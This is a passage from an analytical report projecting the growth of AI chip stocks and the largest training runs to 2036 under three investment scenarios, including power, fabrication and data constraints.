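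Once leading developers have taken over most of the stock, their computing power can keep growing 4× a year only if the whole stock does too. With computing per dollar improving 30% a year, spending would have to triple each year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $9 trillion in 2029, which is why You thought this growth would require an AI-driven economic boom.

The alternative is slower growth, which You distinguishes from a "wall". If spending on chips stays flat, companies still add to the stock every year, and the chips they buy keep improving. Developers can also keep training new models with the computing power they already have.

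### Three scenarios to 2036

The scenarios below differ in how much companies spend, how fast chips improve and how much of the stock one run uses.

| Assumption | Slowing investment | Steady spending growth | AI-driven acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2027 | $1.1 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| Spending from 2028 | $1.2 trillion every year | Grows 20% a year | Grows 40% a year |
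| Yearly gain in H100e per dollar | 30% | 30% | 30% in 2027, then 50% |
| Chip share of the largest run | 1.5% | 2% in 2028, 5% from 2030 | 3% in 2028, 10% from 2030 |

All three start with 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and 33.3 million added in 2026 for $777 billion. Prices are in today's dollars. Owners retire chips after six years.

Each run takes place in the first half of the year shown. The table gives the stock of chips sold by 1 January because chips enter use one quarter after sale, and the run's midpoint is around 1 April. Runs last 180 days and reach 30% of the chips' peak 8-bit performance, which assumes that developers train mostly in 8-bit. Each H100e then contributes 9.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. In the first scenario in 2030, for example, the run uses 1.5% of 313 million H100e, or 4.7 million, for a total of 4.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

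| Scenario | Year | Stock (H100e) | Chip share | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing investment | 2028 | 115 million | 1.5% | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| | 2030 | 310 million | 1.5% | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |
| | 2033 | 850 million | 1.5% | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| | 2036 | 1.9 billion | 1.5% | 2.6 × 10²⁹ |
| Steady spending growth | 2028 | 115 million | 2% | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| | 2030 | 360 million | 5% | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |
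| | 2033 | 1.5 billion | 5% | 6.8 × 10²⁹ |
| | 2036 | 5.6 billion | 5% | 2.6 × 10³⁰ |
| AI-driven acceleration | 2028 | 115 million | 3% | 3.2 × 10²⁸ |
| | 2030 | 510 million | 10% | 4.7 × 10²⁹ |
| | 2033 | 4.7 billion | 10% | 4.4 × 10³⁰ |
| | 2036 | 44 billion | 10% | 4.0 × 10³¹ |

The stock is the same in every scenario in 2028 because spending is the same until then. By 2036, the largest stock is 23 times the smallest. The later figures are very sensitive to the assumptions. If computing per dollar improved by 20% a year instead of 30%, additions in 2035 would be half as large in the first two scenarios.

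The largest run does not keep growing 5× a year in any of the scenarios. At that rate, it would reach about 10³⁴ FLOP in 2036. Even in the acceleration scenario, a run using every AI chip in the world for 180 days would perform only 4 × 10³² FLOP.

#### Slowing investment

This scenario follows the analysts' consensus that capital spending will level off after 2027. Several of the largest buyers already spend more than their businesses bring in, and OpenAI projects that its computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. The scenario also puts little strain on suppliers. If chip efficiency keeps improving at its historical rate, data centres need 22 to 25 GW of new power a year, about as much as they added in 2026.

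Recent forecasts of spending have been too low, which is evidence against a decade of flat spending. Dean expected $600 billion in 2026, and between January and October the largest cloud companies raised their own plans for the year. Demand for computing is also growing faster than supply. Spending would stay flat only if that demand weakened or investors lost confidence in it.

The largest run is forecast to grow only 1.3× a year by the mid-2030s. If research computing grew at the same rate, and Whitfill and colleagues are right, time horizons would double about every 32 months instead of every seven.

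#### Steady spending growth

In this scenario, capital spending reaches $1.9 trillion in 2030 and $4.7 trillion in 2035. The 2035 figure is about 4% of today's world output. S&P Global (2026) forecast that revenue from AI infrastructure would grow 28% a year from 2025 to 2030. That is between the growth rates for capital spending over the same period, which are 24% a year in the first scenario and 36% in this one.

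The scenario's weakness is that it assumes steady growth. Chip makers have had repeated slumps, and nine years of smooth growth in spending would be unusual. The total in 2036 could still be about right if a boom and a slump averaged out. The new power capacity added each year would have to rise to about 36 GW in 2030 and 95 GW in 2035. That is hard, but there is a decade to build the turbines, power lines and factories.

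The 5% chip share requires more concentration than exists today. A developer with 20% of the stock could reach it by using half of its chips for research and putting half of those into one run. The largest run in early 2030 would need about 18 million H100e, close to the 20 million H100e in the supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues projected for June 2030.

#### AI-driven acceleration

Here AI speeds up the work of designing chips, building factories and running the economy, and the gains pay for more computing. Both Davidson's model and GATE include this loop. In Davidson's simulations, the transition from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them happens about 2.5 times as fast because of AI's help.

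The loop is necessary because AI spending reaches $16 trillion in 2035, which would be about 11% of world output if the world economy grew 3% a year. By Carey's figures, US spending on nuclear weapons in the early Cold War was about 4.5% of GDP. For AI spending to be 4.5% of world output in 2035, the world economy would have to grow by about 13% a year from now on.

The strongest reason to doubt the scenario is the amount of physical construction it would require. In 2030, AI chips would need nearly half of all lithography capacity, and about 63 GW of new power even if their efficiency improved 50% a year. Factories that supply chips in 2030 have to be under construction by about 2027, so an acceleration that began in 2030 would come too late for the early rows of the table. By 2036, the stock would draw about 1,000 GW, while Dean puts total US generating capacity at 1,280 GW.

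Davidson's assumptions imply the same bottleneck. He guesses that unlimited AI workers without more machines and equipment would raise economic output only about sixfold, while hardware research would speed up about 100-fold. AI might therefore design much better chips long before it could build enough factories. Computing per dollar could then improve faster than the scenario assumes, while the number of chips grew more slowly.

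The stock is more likely to stay between the first two scenarios until 2030, because the third needs power and factories that companies have not yet started to build. This reasoning is much weaker after 2030, because companies would have time to build them if AI earns enough.

### Whether developers will want runs this large

The scenarios assume that developers will choose to put at least 1.5% of the world's chips into one model. The main economic reason is that a developer pays for training once and can then copy the model for every user. A larger user base therefore justifies a larger run, especially if more training also makes each answer cheaper.

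Using more computing to produce each answer (inference) can replace some training. *GATE* estimates that matching a tenfold larger training run takes ten to 100 times as much inference. At the less favourable ratio, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP that uses 100 times as much computing per answer performs like one trained with 10³¹. This may take much less computing than a new training run for a rare, difficult task, but the larger run is more efficient for an answer that a billion people need. Once inference has increased by a factor of about 100 to 1,000, adding more brings little improvement, and further gains require a larger training run.

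Experiments compete more strongly for chips. OpenAI spent less than a tenth of its research computing budget on final runs in 2024, whereas the 5% and 10% shares are based on the assumption that a developer uses half of its research chips for one model. Dean forecasts that in 2027 the leading developer will use about 20% of its computing for training runs, 35% for experiments and 20% for generating training data. With a fifth of the world's chips, it could use at most 4% of the world's total for a single run.

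A shortage of data could also make very large runs unattractive. Under the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the 2036 runs in the three scenarios would need roughly 0.9, 2.9 and 12 quadrillion tokens. The public web has perhaps 1.5 quadrillion, counting images and video. The smallest run might fit within that supply, but the other two would depend on AI-generated data or reinforcement learning.

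That would blur what counts as one run. If a developer keeps training the same model for years, as *GATE* assumes, the model's total training compute can grow very large even though training never uses more than a few per cent of the world's chips at once.

If developers kept the largest run's share at 1.5% in every scenario, the largest run of 2036 would be about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP with steady spending growth and 6 × 10³⁰ with AI-driven acceleration. Those runs would still be about 800 and 6,000 times the size of Astra, because most of the growth in these scenarios comes from the stock.
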